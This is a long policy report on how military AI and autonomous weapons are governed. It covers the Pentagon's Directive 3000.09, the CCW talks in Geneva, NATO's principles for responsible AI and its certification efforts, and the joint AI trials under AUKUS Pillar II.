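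## The first rules on autonomous weapons, from 2012

On 21 November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which covered which autonomous weapons American forces could develop and what part people should play in using them. No foreign government had to agree to the text, so it is the extreme case of a small group, a single state. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, calls the United States the first country to publish such a detailed policy.

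In November 2013 the parties to the CCW agreed to hold multilateral talks on lethal autonomous weapons, and the talks began in May 2014.

### What the directive covers

In 2012 the Pentagon wanted to make more use of autonomous systems. That summer the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, urged it to use autonomy "more aggressively", as the Federation of American Scientists noted when the Pentagon issued its directive on autonomous weapons. The directive gave weapons developers a procedure to follow.

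The 2012 rules classify weapons by who chooses the target, however sophisticated the software is. They define an autonomous weapon system as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" once someone has activated it. A weapon that a person supervises and can stop still counts as autonomous if it can fire without that person's approval. A semi-autonomous weapon system should engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected.

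The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find and track possible targets, rank them, time the shot and steer a missile in its last seconds, provided that a person decides what to hit. The category includes some homing missiles that lock on after launch. Crews must use these in a way that makes it likely that the missile can detect only targets a person chose. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed drones.

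The directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, but it doesn't define "appropriate". The armed services must also test the weapons realistically, and a weapon that can't complete its attack in the time its commander intended must stop or request further instructions.

Under the 2012 text, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition also had to approve some weapons before formal development and again before fielding, which means putting them into operational use. Semi-autonomous weapons were exempt from this review. So were supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against very fast or very large attacks, as long as they didn't select people as targets. The last exemption was for weapons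 that apply only non-lethal, non-physical force to equipment, such as some jammers. The deputy secretary of defense could waive most of the review if there was an urgent military need.

The directive therefore does not prohibit any type of weapon outright. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) emphasizes this because several news reports have described American policy as a ban.

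### An imagined drone in the senior review

Suppose the US Army wants a small attack drone for places where the enemy jams radio signals. A soldier marks a square on a map, ten kilometres on each side, and launches the drone. It searches the square for up to 40 minutes and attacks any tank it recognises without further human approval. The second version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets out the current procedure and includes a flow chart to help officials decide whether a weapon needs the senior review.

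Officials first ask whether an earlier approval already covers the drone, or whether the Army intends to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon. Under the 2023 definitions, the Army cannot argue that the soldier selected the targets by choosing "tanks" before launch. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a general class of target, or even one model of tank, does not.

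The Army might then redesign the drone so that a soldier must approve each attack unless jamming cuts the link, in which case the drone selects its own targets. It would still need the review. The 2012 text expressly excluded such a drone from the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, and the 2023 text limits that exemption to weapons with no autonomous mode. The other exemptions don't apply, because the drone isn't defending anything and it destroys what it hits.

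Before formal development begins, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must verify seven points. One concerns human judgment, and another concerns the limits on the drone's time and area of operation. A third is whether its method of choosing targets accounts for the risk to everything else in that area, such as a tractor that looks like a tank from above. The other four are protection against failures and tampering, plans for testing, consistency with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and a preliminary legal review.

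Once the Army has a finished drone, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the three officials look at results instead of plans. Testers must have assessed the drone under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to fool it. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't work as intended. Soldiers need training in its limitations, someone has to monitor it for changes that could cause failures, and lawyers must complete their review.

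An approval covers only the drone that the officials examined. If the Army later trained it to attack artillery, or wanted to send it into cities, the change could be large enough to require both reviews again. The deputy secretary can waive the procedure, but in 2012 could not waive the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception, although another paragraph still requires the armed services to review the legality of weapons they acquire.

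The directive sets no numerical standards for any of these steps. It doesn't limit how often the drone may mistake a tractor for a tank, or how large the square may be. It makes one of the under secretaries responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but sets none itself. Two groups of officials could reach opposite decisions from the same test results and both comply with the directive.

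It is also unclear how often the Pentagon has used the senior review. According to Human Rights Watch, a spokesperson said in 2019 that the Pentagon had not yet required any weapon to undergo one. After the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had been or would be subject to review. Perhaps few weapons needed one, or developers kept their designs within the exemptions, or the reviews are secret. Congress now requires notice of any waiver and, through 2029, an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Its members may therefore be able to check whether the Pentagon follows its own rule, but allies and the public cannot.

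### The 2023 revision and the order to rewrite it

The first Trump administration reissued the directive in 2017 without substantive change, and the Biden administration published a revised version on 25 January 2023. The text grew from 15 pages to 24 but imposed no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. Horowitz, who had researched drone exports, was by then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy. In a May 2022 interview, during the revision, he had said that the directive's fundamental approach remained sound (Breaking Defense, 2023).

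Some of the additions tightened the rules. A weapon must now stay within an intended geographical area as well as an intended time, and the definition of a specific target group is new. The revision also created a working group to advise on which weapons need the senior review, and added the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI from February 2020.

The exemptions from senior review became wider. Supervised autonomous weapons may now protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels without that review, as long as they fire only at equipment. A weapon that defends a base no longer has to be located there to be exempt. These changes could matter more as armed forces buy more uncrewed vehicles, since each might carry or rely on one of these weapons for defence.

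Human Rights Watch criticised the removal of several references to "control", a word American diplomats had repeatedly objected to in multilateral talks. A Pentagon official replied that the word had caused confusion about how control differs from judgment. Human Rights Watch also worried that a new definition of "unintended engagement" would cover attacks on the wrong target but not other unintended harm to civilians. This concern seems overstated, because the definition still includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage, in a clause that Human Rights Watch left out.

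On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a further update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mainly about speeding up the use of AI in national security. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, doubted that the Pentagon could analyse the risks properly in so short a time. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops by mistake, and warned that the United States could lose access to bases abroad because of accidents.

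Others thought the definitions needed work. Tan (2026) called for updating them in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposed treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The 2023 directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it may not cover a program that only recommends targets to officers.

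The deadline for the update was 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, or what a new version would change. By law the department must tell the defence committees of Congress about any modification within 30 days, but the public may not see the text. A Senate panel has approved its own rules, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

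### Whether "appropriate" rules anything out

CNAS (2023) pointed out in an annotated copy of the revision that the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment has survived since 2012. It is also the most criticised part of the directive. Human Rights Watch objects that neither version makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. On this reading, the Pentagon could call almost any arrangement appropriate, including one in which a person only switches the weapon on.

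The US government answered this in a paper for the CCW in August 2018, which the Congressional Research Service quotes. It called "appropriate" a "flexible term" and argued that no single level of judgment suits every weapon, every kind of warfare or even every function within one weapon. Under American policy, judgment refers to wider decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not to manual control of it. The soldier who marked the square might therefore have exercised enough judgment without seeing the tank.

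There is a good case for some flexibility. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles over open water has only seconds to react, and requiring a person to approve every shot would make it useless. Firing without that approval in a crowded street would be reckless. But a rule can vary with the circumstances and still set a minimum level of human involvement for each, and the 2018 paper argues for variation without setting any minimum.

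The complaint about who decides is weaker, because the directive specifies which officials must be satisfied when a weapon goes to senior review. "Meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners prefer, is no easier to measure than the directive's wording. Their proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is more precise, because an inspector with access to a weapon's design could check whether the weapon complies.

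### The CCW from 2014 to 2022

The CCW is a framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. In 1995 its parties used one to ban blinding laser weapons pre-emptively, which made the treaty a natural forum for discussing autonomous weapons.

Under the consensus rule, the chair proposes a text and the parties adopt it if nobody objects. One party can therefore block a decision at several stages. The expert group needs consensus for its report, and it can discuss only what its mandate allows. The parties set that mandate by consensus, at their annual meetings or at the review conferences they hold about every five years. A new protocol would also need consensus, and would bind only the states that chose to join it.

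The parties held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then replaced them with the formal GGE. The group was due to start in August 2017, but the parties cancelled that session because some governments had not paid their dues. It first met that November. In August 2018 it agreed on ten guiding principles, and in 2019 it added an eleventh, on how people and machines interact.

The first principle is that international humanitarian law continues to apply fully to lethal autonomous weapons. Others are that people remain responsible for the use of these weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and that the weapons should be used within a responsible chain of human command. States should assess risks and guard against hacking, theft by terrorists and proliferation. They should determine whether a new weapon would be illegal, as their existing obligations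 require, and consider whether the technology could help armies comply with the law. They should avoid describing machines as if they were human. The last two principles are that peaceful uses of the technology should be protected and that the CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject.

These principles settled that existing law covers autonomous weapons and that no government can defend an unlawful attack by blaming the machine. Russia, China and the United States accepted this, as did the states that wanted a ban. But the principles don't define autonomous weapons, prohibit any of them, or resolve whether states need new law. The principle added in 2019 lets the "quality and extent" of human involvement depend on the operational context and the weapon's characteristics.

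That last disagreement prevented a consensus to open negotiations at the Review Conference of December 2021. By then a majority of states favoured a legally binding instrument, according to Human Rights Watch. The United States opposed one and proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which won little support. Russia and India also saw no need for a treaty. The conference instead gave the GGE ten more days of meetings in 2022 to consider proposals and possible measures. The group met but agreed no new rules.

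### Speed and precision compared

| | Directive 3000.09 | CCW guiding principles |
|---|---|---|
| First agreed text | November 2012 | August 2018, expanded in 2019 |
| Who accepted it | One government department | All parties to the CCW |
| Force | Binding within the Pentagon, which can revise it or waive the senior review | Non-binding |
| Autonomous weapon defined | Yes | No |
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Human responsibility for decisions on using weapons |
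| Review of new weapons | Legal review, and for some weapons approval by senior officials at two stages | Legal review, as existing law requires |
| Weapons newly prohibited | None | None |

The Pentagon issued its rules nearly six years before the GGE agreed on its first ten principles. Part of that gap comes from the late start in Geneva, and part from three years of informal meetings that had no authority to agree on anything. Once the GGE began work, it needed only nine months. The Pentagon was sometimes slow too, even with no other government to persuade. Breaking Defense reported details of a revision in May 2022, eight months before the Pentagon published it.

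The directive is more precise than the guiding principles, mainly about procedure. An auditor with access to the files could establish whether the right officials approved a weapon, whether they did so twice and whether lawyers reviewed it, but could not establish that the level of human judgment was too low. Under the guiding principles, an auditor would have much less to check on either procedure or human judgment, apart from the legal reviews that many states already had to conduct.

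### What other states took from the directive

The Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons has probably spread more widely than the rest of its 2012 rules. The common description, as Bruun and colleagues give it, adds "identify" to the Pentagon's "select and engage" but is otherwise close to the 2012 wording. The resemblance doesn't prove that others copied it, and CCW states still haven't agreed on a definition. But they have spent years arguing over the same elements, including what it means to select a target.

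The phrase about human judgment has had a more mixed reception. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the American wording with that of US allies. A British defence policy of November 2024 requires "appropriate human oversight", and wider British doctrine refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". Britain thus shares the American view that the right level of human involvement depends on context, but uses the word "control", which the Pentagon has been removing from its own text. The GGE's later draft, its "rolling text", combines the two words in "context-appropriate human control and judgment".

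The American argument about context also resembles the guiding principle that the GGE added in 2019, a year after the United States submitted its paper. American diplomats may have helped to shape that principle. But other governments had their own reasons to want flexible wording and would not have needed the directive to think of it.

There is less evidence that anyone copied the senior review, which requires approval before development and again before fielding. Many states review new weapons for legality, but Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions has required its parties to do so since the 1970s. The United States has never joined that protocol. A British or Australian legal review of an autonomous weapon is therefore poor evidence that the directive set a norm.

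NATO's principles of October 2021 have the clearest match in wording, but it comes from a different American text. They call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", the same words as in the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon had adopted twenty months earlier.

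## NATO's principles for responsible use of AI, from 2021

The Pentagon adopted its five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, on the advice of the Defense Innovation Board, which had consulted companies, academics and the public for 15 months. The board's chair was Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. In the Pentagon's announcement, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidt said the United States would play "a leadership role in ensuring democracies adopt emerging technology responsibly".

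NATO soon adopted much of the text. Its defence ministers endorsed a general strategy on new technologies in February 2021, and on 21 October they agreed on the alliance's first AI strategy (NATO, 2021). NATO published only a summary of the AI strategy, which contains the six Principles of Responsible Use. The principles came eight months after the general strategy, about as quickly as the GGE had produced its first ten principles.

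| Subject | Pentagon, February 2020 | NATO, October 2021 | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | No separate principle, though the announcement refers to existing law | *Lawfulness*: follow national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law | Added |
| Responsibility | *Responsible*: staff use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible | *Responsibility and accountability*: the same phrase, plus "clear human responsibility" | Carried over, with accountability added |
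| Understanding | *Traceable*: relevant staff understand the technology, and methods and data sources are "transparent and auditable" | *Explainability and traceability*: applications are "appropriately understandable and transparent", with checks by NATO or a member state | Reworded, without "auditable" |
| Reliability | *Reliable*: "explicit, well-defined uses", with testing for safety, security and effectiveness | *Reliability*: "explicit, well-defined use cases", with testing for safety, security and robustness | Nearly identical, with certification added |
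| Control | *Governable*: staff can detect unintended consequences and switch systems off | *Governability*: the same, plus "appropriate human-machine interaction" | Carried over and extended |
| Bias | *Equitable*: "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias" | *Bias mitigation*: "proactive steps" to minimise it, including in data sets | Renamed and slightly extended |

NATO's summary attributes the principles to "Allied approaches" and work in international forums, without naming the Pentagon. But five of the six have an American counterpart, and the wording matches well beyond the phrase about judgment and care. One US government department's text had become the common position of 30 states. This was the easiest kind of adoption to achieve, since the adopting states were allies and the United States took part in the decision.

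The changes made the text a little less precise. NATO dropped the word "auditable", which meant that somebody else could check the method. The Pentagon had also specified that "relevant personnel" should understand its systems, while NATO did not specify who should be able to understand them. However, NATO added accountability and a reference to human rights law, which some European governments might have found lacking in the American list.

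### What the principles ask of one program

When the Pentagon announced its principles, Fox 5 New York's *DOD adopts 'ethical principles' for Artificial Intelligence* gave the example of systems that scan aerial imagery for targets. Suppose a NATO member buys such a program to scan live video from surveillance drones and flag anything it classifies as a military vehicle. An analyst checks each flag and passes the convincing ones to an officer, who decides whether to attack. The American directive on autonomous weapons may not cover the program, since it doesn't fire weapons, but NATO's principles apply to every type of AI application.

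Lawfulness means that lawyers must check whether the force can use the program and still distinguish civilians from combatants. If the force also flies the drones over its own territory in peacetime, human rights law on privacy may apply too. This principle adds no new legal duty, because the member state already had to obey those laws.

Under the principle of responsibility and accountability, a person must answer for each mark that goes to the officer. If the program produces 200 marks an hour, one analyst has 18 seconds for each. The principle also calls for appropriate levels of judgment and care, but that wording doesn't settle whether 18 seconds is enough.

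To meet the principle of explainability and traceability, the program might show the analyst which features led it to mark a vehicle, along with a confidence score. The force would also keep records of the training footage, the software version and each decision, so that investigators could reconstruct how a mistaken attack happened.

The reliability principle starts with a defined use, such as finding vehicles on open farmland in summer. Testers then try the program under those conditions, and a unit that wants to use it in a snow-covered city needs new tests. The principle sets no pass mark. Suppose drones film 10,000 vehicles in a day, 100 of them military. The program correctly flags 95 of those as military but also flags 198 (2 per cent) of the 9,900 civilian vehicles. It has classified about 98 per cent of all the vehicles correctly, but only 95 of its 293 flags, about a third, are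 right. A supplier and a cautious officer could both cite the principle, one to call the program reliable and the other to refuse to use it.

Governability requires that staff can notice when the program does something unintended, such as starting to mark tractors after an update, and can switch it off. In practice the unit also has to be able to work without the program, or nobody will want to switch it off.

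To mitigate bias, the force would check where the training footage came from. If it came from a war in which fighters drove pick-up trucks, the program may mark farmers' pick-ups elsewhere. NATO's summary gives gender and ethnicity as examples of bias, which would matter more for a program that recognises people.

An auditor with access to the files could confirm that tests, records and an off switch exist. But NATO's principles set no limit on errors and no minimum for how much attention the analyst must pay, and unlike the Pentagon's directive, they don't specify which officials must approve anything.

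### The missing certification standard

Someone has to turn principles this general into questions that a software team can answer. In October 2022 NATO's defence ministers gave that job to a new Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board. Each member state nominates one expert, from fields such as engineering, law or philosophy. The Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use* reports that Nikos Loutas, NATO's head of data and AI policy, has presented the board as the way to keep the principles from being merely theoretical. But the board's founding text, published by NATO, also requires it to avoid "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly.

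The text provides for self-assessment, in which people who lead AI projects inside NATO periodically judge whether their own project follows the principles. This takes few resources and makes a team think about questions it might otherwise skip. But it is a weak check, because the assessors usually want their project to continue.

The board's more ambitious task was to write a certification standard for responsible AI. The founding text describes it as a process standard, which governs how a team works, including how it documents data, runs tests and records decisions. A product standard would specify what the finished system must achieve. So even a completed NATO standard might not limit how many false marks the drone-video program may produce.

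NATO (2023) announced when the board first met on 7 February 2023 that the standard was due by the end of that year. The standard would help industries and institutions across the alliance and turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances", notably on governability, traceability and reliability.

NATO appears to have missed this deadline and may never have issued the standard. In May 2024 an adviser at NATO headquarters, Nguyen (2024), listed the alliance's milestones on new technologies in *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*. The list includes the creation of the board but no certification standard. Nguyen also said that one of the main challenges was that technology was outpacing rules and standards. Two months later, NATO's revised AI strategy still described standards and assessment templates as outcomes to work towards. The detailed timeline on NATO's web page *Innovation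 and technology* (2026), updated on 30 November 2026, records the start of work on the standard in February 2023 but not its completion.

One piece of contrary evidence comes from Herzog and Kunertova (2024), who write in *NATO and Emerging Technologies*, based on interviews with senior NATO officials, that a "NATO Responsible AI User certification" now backs the strategy. But they also describe the board as having been set up to begin working on a certification standard. They may have meant a separate certificate for users, or described a plan as if it were finished. NATO could also have issued the standard internally without announcing it, but a standard meant partly for industry would be of little use if companies couldn't read it.

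The board was also meant to produce a set of toolkits, and at least one exists. The Pentagon published its own toolkit in November 2023, an interactive checklist that takes officials through the laws, ethics and good practice of building AI. A year later Matthew Johnson, then the Pentagon's director of responsible AI, said his team had developed a version with NATO and matched it to the alliance's principles. He told Breaking Defense that this version was not public (*Pentagon developing 'Responsible AI' guides for defense, intelligence, interagency — even allies*).

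The American material gives some idea of what NATO's version might contain. The US Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit* links its questions to the five American principles at every stage of a system's life. CSIAC's *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024), a presentation from a Pentagon information centre, lists examples of such tools, including data cards, which record where data came from and what it leaves out, and model cards, which record a model's abilities and limits. It also lists catalogues of common failures and analyses of possible harm. For the drone-video program, a data card might show that all the footage came from one desert, and the harm analysis might cover what happens to the driver of a wrongly marked truck.

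### What binds NATO and what its members may ignore

In the 2021 summary, "Allies and NATO commit" to the six principles. Both have made the same political promise, but the tools for keeping it apply to them differently. NATO's headquarters, commands and agencies, which it calls the NATO Enterprise, must follow the certification standard "once issued", and their project leaders must complete the self-assessments. NATO has also promised to assess risks before it deploys AI. National armed forces "may choose" to use the toolkits and the board's recommendations.

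This makes a system's ownership more important than its risk. NATO has its own fleet of surveillance drones, as Herzog and Kunertova note. If the imagined program analysed video from that fleet, its managers would have to assess it against the principles. If the Italian air force ran the same program on video from Italian drones, Italy could skip the self-assessment and decline the toolkit. By early 2023 the alliance's own bodies were trying AI in cyber defence and imagery analysis, and NATO has since bought commercial AI software for its commands. But member states own most of the alliance's weapons and decide how to use them.

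Herzog and Kunertova conclude that NATO has neither the capacity nor the mandate to monitor what its members adopt or to enforce its standards on them. They argue that the success of the AI strategy "depends entirely on national implementation", and that the alliance loses credibility if some members ignore principles it has published in all their names.

NATO has an older way to align its members' practices, the standardization agreement, or STANAG. Members agree to implement a common standard, in full or in part, and each then writes it into its own manuals and contracts. A member can state reservations or stay out. A STANAG is often a short cover document that points to a separate technical text. *Katalog chinnih standartiv NATO*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, lists the STANAGs in force in August 2026. STANAG 1135, for example, covers which fuels and lubricants allied forces can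 substitute for one another. Its cover agreement dates from November 2017 and the current version of its technical text from March 2025, so specialists can update the details without a new agreement.

Fuel standards work well partly because failure is obvious. If a ship can't burn an ally's fuel, its navy finds out that day and has a strong reason to fix the problem. An analyst who approves marks too quickly causes allies no such trouble until something goes wrong. Members are therefore more likely to standardise the parts of military AI that have to connect. Herzog and Kunertova report that joint testing has already produced new standardization agreements on aerial and ground robotics. The review board's founding text does not make the certification standard a STANAG, so members would have to take a further step before NATO could expect them to implement it.

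The Ukrainian catalogue is also modest evidence of adoption outside NATO. Ukraine depends on equipment from NATO countries, so it has a practical reason to know their standards. It has no comparable reason to copy the AI principles unless its partners make them a condition of sale or joint work.

### Accepting another ally's tests

Johnson offered member states a practical reason to align their tests: they might not have to repeat one another's. The Pentagon wants to link its forces' sensors and weapons with those of its allies, and to do this quickly, each country must trust the others' software. If an ally certifies a model through a process that matches the American one, "we may not have to run it through our process," Johnson said. He called this mutual recognition "reciprocity."

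NATO members could avoid many repeat reviews by accepting one another's, because software changes so often. A company that sold the drone-video program to all 32 members and updated it four times a year could face 128 national reviews annually. If every member accepted the first review of each update, there would be four. The actual reduction would be smaller, since few companies sell to all the members and not every update needs a full review. Even so, a small defence ministry with few AI specialists would benefit a lot if it could rely on a larger ministry's tests.

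But mutual recognition would need more than a shared checklist. Tests of the program over Norwegian snow are a poor guide to how it performs over Greek islands, so a certificate should count only for conditions similar to those of the test. Governments might have to show one another secret test data. They would also have to agree on a pass mark, or suppliers would get the whole alliance's approval by taking their software to the most lenient country. The principles don't provide this, and a process standard alone wouldn't either.

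Johnson described reciprocity as a long-term ambition. NATO's timeline up to November 2026 lists no agreement among members to accept one another's AI certificates, though the alliance has built much of the equipment and organisation for shared testing. By March 2024 its network for supporting start-ups included 182 test centres in 28 member countries. In June 2025 NATO's leaders endorsed a Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which is meant to bring new technologies into service within 24 months, partly by creating "NATO standards of approval" that make investing in new products less risky. In March 2026 a NATO range in Latvia began its first testing campaign for uncrewed systems. That July the alliance announced a marketplace of counter-drone systems that NATO has tested, as part of an investment of more than $40 billion over five years.

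These projects might do more to create a de facto standard than the principles have, since manufacturers outside the alliance will want access to a market of that size. But the tests would not necessarily spread *responsible* use. NATO describes the systems in the marketplace as tested, compatible and available for purchase, and a drone interceptor could be all three without meeting any demanding standard of explainability.

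### The 2024 revision and the split with Washington

NATO revised its AI strategy at the Washington summit of July 2024, mainly because of generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code. The revision kept the same six principles. The alliance again published only a summary, and Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) found few details in it.

The new goals in NATO's summary include a testing system across the alliance and a larger role in shaping international norms. The summary also recommends that responsible adoption reflect the General Assembly's "landmark resolution on AI", presumably the resolution of March 2024, which deals only with non-military AI. This is a small reversal of the usual order, in which alliances write principles and the United Nations follows.

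NATO has some influence over its members through the NATO Defence Planning Process, in which it assigns them targets for the capabilities they should have. The revised strategy calls for "measurable steps" to integrate AI into allied forces through this process. The corresponding goal on responsible use is "a growing range" of standards, templates and good practices. A government could therefore miss a target by adopting AI slowly, but not necessarily by adopting it carelessly.

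The United States, NATO's largest member, then changed its policy. The International Centre for Defence and Security (2026), a research centre in Estonia, argues in a paper of 24 November that the second Trump administration has "cast aside many of the concerns" behind NATO's strategy because of competition with China. It cites the June 2026 presidential memorandum on speeding up military AI, which also ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09, and the Pentagon's new AI strategy. According to the paper, European governments had assumed that American policy would stay within NATO's consensus and that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would still comply with the principles.

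The paper is part of a series on making NATO more European and recommends that Europe build its own AI industry. Its evidence on this point consists of American policy documents. It doesn't identify an American system that breaches any of NATO's principles, which would be hard to do because the principles are so broad. A change in priorities is also different from a withdrawal, and NATO's web page still listed all six principles in late November 2026. It isn't clear whether the new version of Directive 3000.09, if the Pentagon has finished it, keeps the 2023 requirement that weapons follow the Pentagon's own ethical principles.

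European governments have also moved towards faster adoption, so the contrast is less sharp than the centre suggests. They joined the United States in endorsing the Rapid Adoption Action Plan, under which members are supposed to simplify procurement and "accept risk". The centre's own paper calls on European allies to deploy military AI faster, but coherently and safely.

Still, the worry about purchases is serious. NATO's members promised to apply the principles to any AI they consider for deployment, so a European buyer can't leave compliance to the American seller. The buyer needs to see test results and know something about the training data. If the Pentagon stops asking its suppliers for such records, European ministries will have to demand them themselves, with smaller orders and less bargaining power.

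### Whether the principles changed anything

There is little public evidence that the principles affected national practice. Such evidence could be a contract that required compliance with them, a system that a member altered or rejected because of them, or a doctrine that changed after 2021 and cited them as the reason. Military secrecy may hide some cases, though governments usually like to publicise responsible behaviour.

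Similar wording in national policies is weak evidence that NATO influenced them. NATO acknowledged in 2021 that some allies already had their own principles, and others could borrow directly from the American text. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes NATO's strategy as "relatively similar" to the Pentagon's principles. Its section on Britain reports that the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo considered the Defense Innovation Board's proposals when she formulated principles for defence.

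Some researchers consider the common vocabulary a result in its own right. Herzog and Kunertova argue that published principles help NATO signal its values to technology companies, whose engineers are often reluctant to do military work. In October 2022, for example, a group of robot makers including Boston Dynamics pledged not to weaponise their products. The common vocabulary also made it easier for Johnson's team to adapt the American toolkit for NATO, because they could match one set of principles to the other.

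The common text also gives allies a standard to hold one another to. The Estonian centre could accuse the United States of leaving a consensus only because the allies had already reached one. This is a real but limited function of a norm, since so far it has given critics an argument without visibly changing American policy.

Herzog and Kunertova also think NATO might lose military advantage by accepting limits that Russia and China reject. This risk is probably small while the principles remain so vague. It would grow if NATO issued strict standards, which may help explain why members have not rushed to make the principles binding. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, partly reconciles secrecy with explainability by recommending that NATO keep its sensitive AI opaque to adversaries without weakening accountability inside the alliance.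 An analyst could then understand the drone-video program while an enemy could not. Non-members and the public would be unable to check it either, so they would have to trust NATO to comply.

The vocabulary also isn't entirely shared. In January 2026 NATO's Science and Technology Organization published a study of "meaningful human control" in military AI, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026). The six principles don't use that phrase, and the Pentagon had removed several references to "control" from its directive three years before the study.

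## AUKUS Pillar II: joint trials, shared licences and common equipment, from 2021

NATO started with principles and then struggled to write tests for them, while Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States started with joint trials. Their engineers have flown, driven and fired equipment together under AUKUS Pillar II since 2023, but the three governments have published little about the rules for using it.

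### How Pillar II is organised

The three governments announced AUKUS in September 2021. Pillar I is meant to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II began with cyber, AI, quantum technology and undersea systems. In April 2022 the leaders added hypersonic weapons and electronic warfare, which means jamming or deceiving an enemy's radios and sensors. They also set up groups of officials for innovation and information sharing.

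The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS advanced capabilities* now lists six areas of technology, one of which is "autonomy and artificial intelligence". The AI work extends well beyond that area. Much of the public work is in undersea warfare, where drones are often out of contact with their operators and have to navigate and interpret sounds by themselves.

Pillar II's stated mission is to develop and deliver advanced capabilities faster, with a focus on "near-term warfighting objectives". That mission doesn't include writing rules for military AI, so any norm from Pillar II would probably be a by-product of making equipment work together. Each country still has its own budget, reviews its own weapons and commands its own forces.

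### Swapping and retraining AI models in flight

Britain hosted the first AUKUS trial of AI and autonomy at Upavon, in Wiltshire, on 28 April 2023. More than 70 military staff, civilian officials and contractors took part. Drones from the three countries flew as a single swarm and used AI to find and track military vehicles on the ground. The partners exchanged AI models and retrained some of them while the drones were in the air. The British government described both the exchange and the retraining as world firsts.

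Countries that exchange models need compatible equipment and consistent labels. Suppose a British drone is to run an Australian model trained to recognise armoured vehicles. The drone's camera has to supply images in a format the model can process, and its computer has to be able to run the software. If the Australians count a tank as an "armoured vehicle" but the British list tanks separately, the two countries' combined picture will contain errors even though both models work.

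Retraining in flight is useful because the enemy adapts. If a model fails to spot tanks under a new type of camouflage net, analysts can label fresh images, retrain it and send the new version to the drones by radio. The swarm might then find the tanks on its next pass, rather than months later after an official update.

But once updated, the model on the drone is no longer the one testers approved. An adjustment that helps it find tanks under nets might also make it mistake covered farm machinery for tanks. Directive 3000.09 can require new senior reviews after a large enough change to an autonomous weapon, and NATO's reliability principle calls for testing throughout a system's life, but neither was written for models that are updated every few hours.

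The partners could run each new version against a fixed set of images before sending it to the drones. A larger set would make it easier to tell a real change in accuracy from chance. Suppose the old model wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian vehicles and the new one flags 4 per cent. With 100 test images of civilian vehicles, the testers would expect about two false alarms from the old model and four from the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. With 1,000 images, they would expect about 20 and 40, which is much less likely to be chance. Three countries that pooled their images could build a large test set sooner than any one of them alone, and an agreed limit on false alarms would give them a precise common standard. The British announcement included neither a limit nor any error rates from the trial.

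### Robotic vehicles under electronic attack

The second trial took place in South Australia in late 2023. British and American robotic ground vehicles carried out missions by themselves while the trial team tried to disrupt them with electronic warfare, lasers aimed at their sensors, and interference with their position and timing signals. The aim was to find and fix weaknesses.

The governments named the types of attack but did not say how many vehicles completed their missions. They had good reason to withhold this, since an enemy would want to know which attack worked best, but the missing detail makes the trial less useful as a model for others. A foreign army could copy the list of attacks, but to repeat the test it would need to know how strong the jamming was, how long the vehicles went without a satellite signal and what counted as a pass.

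In December 2023 the three partners' defence ministers said they would put common AI algorithms on the P-8A, a patrol aircraft that all three countries already fly, to process data from one another's sonobuoys. Sonobuoys are floating sensors that aircraft drop into the sea to listen for submarines. This project might do more than a drone swarm to establish a common practice, because crews would use the software on ordinary patrols.

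### A British drone and an American torpedo

Since 2024 the most visible trials have been at sea, in a series of exercises called Maritime Big Play. The partners brought uncrewed vessels and aircraft to Jervis Bay in Australia in October 2024. The following summer, operators in Australia controlled the Royal Navy's experimental uncrewed submarine, Excalibur, in British waters more than 10,000 miles away.

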